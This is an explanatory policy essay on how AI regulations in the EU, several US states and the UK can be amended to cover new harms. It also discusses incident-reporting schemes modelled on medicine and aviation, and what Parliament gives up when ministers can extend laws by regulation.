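Some parts of EU and American state laws are easier to change than others. Adding to the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5 takes full legislation, which the European Commission must propose and the European Parliament and national governments must agree on. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether this list and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III need amending, but does not require it to add anything. The first assessment was due in August 2025, and the Commission's bill that November contained no ban on sexual deepfakes.

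The Commission can change Annex III by a delegated act, the EU's rough equivalent of secondary legislation. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. They can block the act but not rewrite it. The Commission may add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as uses already on the list. It could add home insurance, because life and health insurance are already listed under essential services, but not companion chatbots, which belong to none of the eight areas.

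The Commission can use the same three-month procedure to adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk as training becomes more efficient or chips improve. Despite having this procedure, it has kept the original threshold of 10^25 operations since 2024, while models have changed a great deal. It may have good reasons, such as its power to designate smaller models individually.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the thresholds for computation and revenue. The legislature must then pass a bill to make any change, which would normally take effect the following January. In the earlier example, a dangerous ability now needs 2 × 10^26 operations, and that number falls by two-thirds every year. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January 2027, the computation needed would fall below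 the old threshold before the new one applied.

In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can add reporting requirements by regulation, but cannot redefine which developers the law covers. Colorado's attorney general can write rules about explanations and human review under SB 26-189, but extending the law to a new setting, such as dating apps, would require another bill. The legislature usually meets only from January to May.

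| Change | Who decides | Evidence | Time taken or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| New banned practice in the EU | Commission proposes, Parliament and national governments agree | Annual assessment, though in 2026 mainly a scandal | 11 months from the first Grok images to a binding ban |
| New high-risk use in the EU | Commission, unless Parliament or national governments object | Risk equal to that of listed uses, including reported harm | Drafting, then 3 to 6 months |
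| New EU compute threshold | As above | Progress in training methods and chips | As above, but unchanged since 2024 |
| New definitions in California | Legislature | Yearly advice from a state department | About a year after the advice |
| New reporting rules in New York | State office | Its oversight of developers | Law applies from January 2027 |
| New setting in Colorado | Legislature | None specified | Next session, at the earliest |
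| New services under the UK Online Safety Act | Minister, with Parliament's approval | Public consultation | Promised in February 2026, regulations due in 2027 |

In the UK, and perhaps in the EU too, deciding what to do has taken longer than the formal steps to amend the law. A legislature that wants faster amendments should therefore consider how officials get evidence of harms as well as the amendment procedure, because officials who learn about a harm from the newspapers will start late however fast the procedure is.

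### Learning from incidents

Medicine has dealt with unforeseen harms for much longer. In the 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and in 1964 the UK began the Yellow Card scheme, under which doctors report suspected side effects. They can report a harm that is not on any list, and they do not have to prove that the drug caused it. The regulator then looks for patterns in the reports.

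One method compares proportions, which is useful because nobody knows how many people suffered a side effect without reporting it. Suppose an AI regulator has 1,000 reports about one companion chatbot, of which 30 describe delusions, and 20,000 about all other chatbots, of which 100 do. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so delusions are six times as common among the reports about this companion:

(30 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 20,000) = 6

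Evans, Waller and Davis, who developed this method with Yellow Card data in 2001, treated a ratio of at least two as worth investigating if there were three or more cases and chance was an unlikely explanation. A high ratio does not prove that the companion causes delusions. Its users may already have been more fragile, or a television programme may have prompted them to send reports. But the regulator would know which company to question without having had to predict the harm.

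Incident reports can directly support a change to Annex III. The Commission must consider, among other factors, whether a use has already caused harm, as shown for instance by reports or documented allegations to national authorities. But the Act's duty to report incidents with AI systems falls on the providers of high-risk systems, so it does not cover uses that are not yet on the list. The Commission most needs to know about these uses, but would have to rely on complaints and the press to learn about them.

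Laws on the most capable models have a related problem because they define which incidents developers must report. The summer's break-ins may not have met California's definition. Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed a different approach in February 2026. His amendment to the cyber bill would have required incident reports to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way not previously seen in that sector, even if someone prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). A hospital can answer this without a list of possible failures, but it needs to know what has gone wrong in other hospitals, so the regulator would have to share earlier reports.

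Compulsory reporting has produced little public evidence so far. California has accepted reports since January 2026, but its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin that same month. The EU has received at least one report from OpenAI, about the German wiki, but has not published it. The UK has no general duty to report AI incidents. The public learned about Grok's images from users and journalists, and about the break-in at Hugging Face from OpenAI's announcement.

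Companies have reason to report as little as they can, because a report may lead to a fine or a lawsuit. American aviation reduced this problem by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect pilots' reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake usually escapes a penalty. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for reports of near misses. That protection would be much harder to defend if someone was injured, because the victim may need the same information to sue.

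### What Parliament gives up

Letting ministers extend a law quickly through regulations weakens democratic control over what the law covers. Parliament can approve or reject the regulations but normally cannot amend them, and the House of Commons last rejected a set in 1979. Suppose a minister's regulations covered both companion chatbots, which nearly all MPs want to regulate, and code generators, which many MPs see no need to regulate. MPs would have to accept both or leave companion chatbots unregulated, and they would almost certainly accept both.

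Two House of Lords committees criticised this way of making law in November 2021. *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat* argued that power was moving from Parliament to ministers, partly through "skeleton" bills that leave most of the policy to later regulations. The committees were especially wary of powers that let ministers amend Acts of Parliament. According to CMS's *The “world’s most ambitious” consultation on social media?* (2026), the amendment that became section 216A gave ministers broad power to do so. In December 2021, the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, which Collins chaired, made the narrower criticism that a power for ministers to change Ofcom's codes to fit government policy would threaten the regulator's independence.

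The danger is greater for a law about speech than for one about food labels. A minister who can decide which chatbots must suppress illegal content also has some influence over what millions of people can ask. Section 216A limits this influence by requiring a link to illegal content or serious crime. A future government could not use it simply to stop chatbots from criticising ministers, but it could press companies to interpret vague offences broadly.

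The government argues that full legislation can be too slow to help anyone. The Online Safety Act took four and a half years from the first plan to the final vote. CMS notes that the bill went through many versions in that time, and doubts whether a faster process would produce a better law. Longer debate does give members more chances to find gaps, but technology can create new ones in the meantime. ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was considering the bill, and even with the extra scrutiny, Parliament did not notice standalone chatbots.

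Fair notice is easier to reconcile with speed. A company can prepare for regulations just as well as for an Act if it can read the final text several months before it has to comply. The EU's nudification ban gave providers more than four months between entry into force and compliance, but the guidelines were still a draft on the day the ban took effect. The start-up in Leeds that is building a companion today knows that ministers may regulate it, and has until 26 January to comment. It does not yet know what precautions it will need, so it may have to rebuild the product.

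British drug law has a compromise that would suit some AI harms. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a new substance temporarily. The ban takes effect at once and can last up to a year. It lapses after 40 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. During the year, expert advisers study whether a permanent ban is justified. Ministers first used this power in April 2012 against methoxetamine, a ketamine substitute, and Parliament approved a permanent ban early in 2013.

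A similar order could make a company switch off one feature, such as the button that let people edit strangers' photographs on X, while Parliament considered a lasting rule. It would be less suitable for a whole chatbot that people relied on for work, and useless against a model that people had already downloaded.
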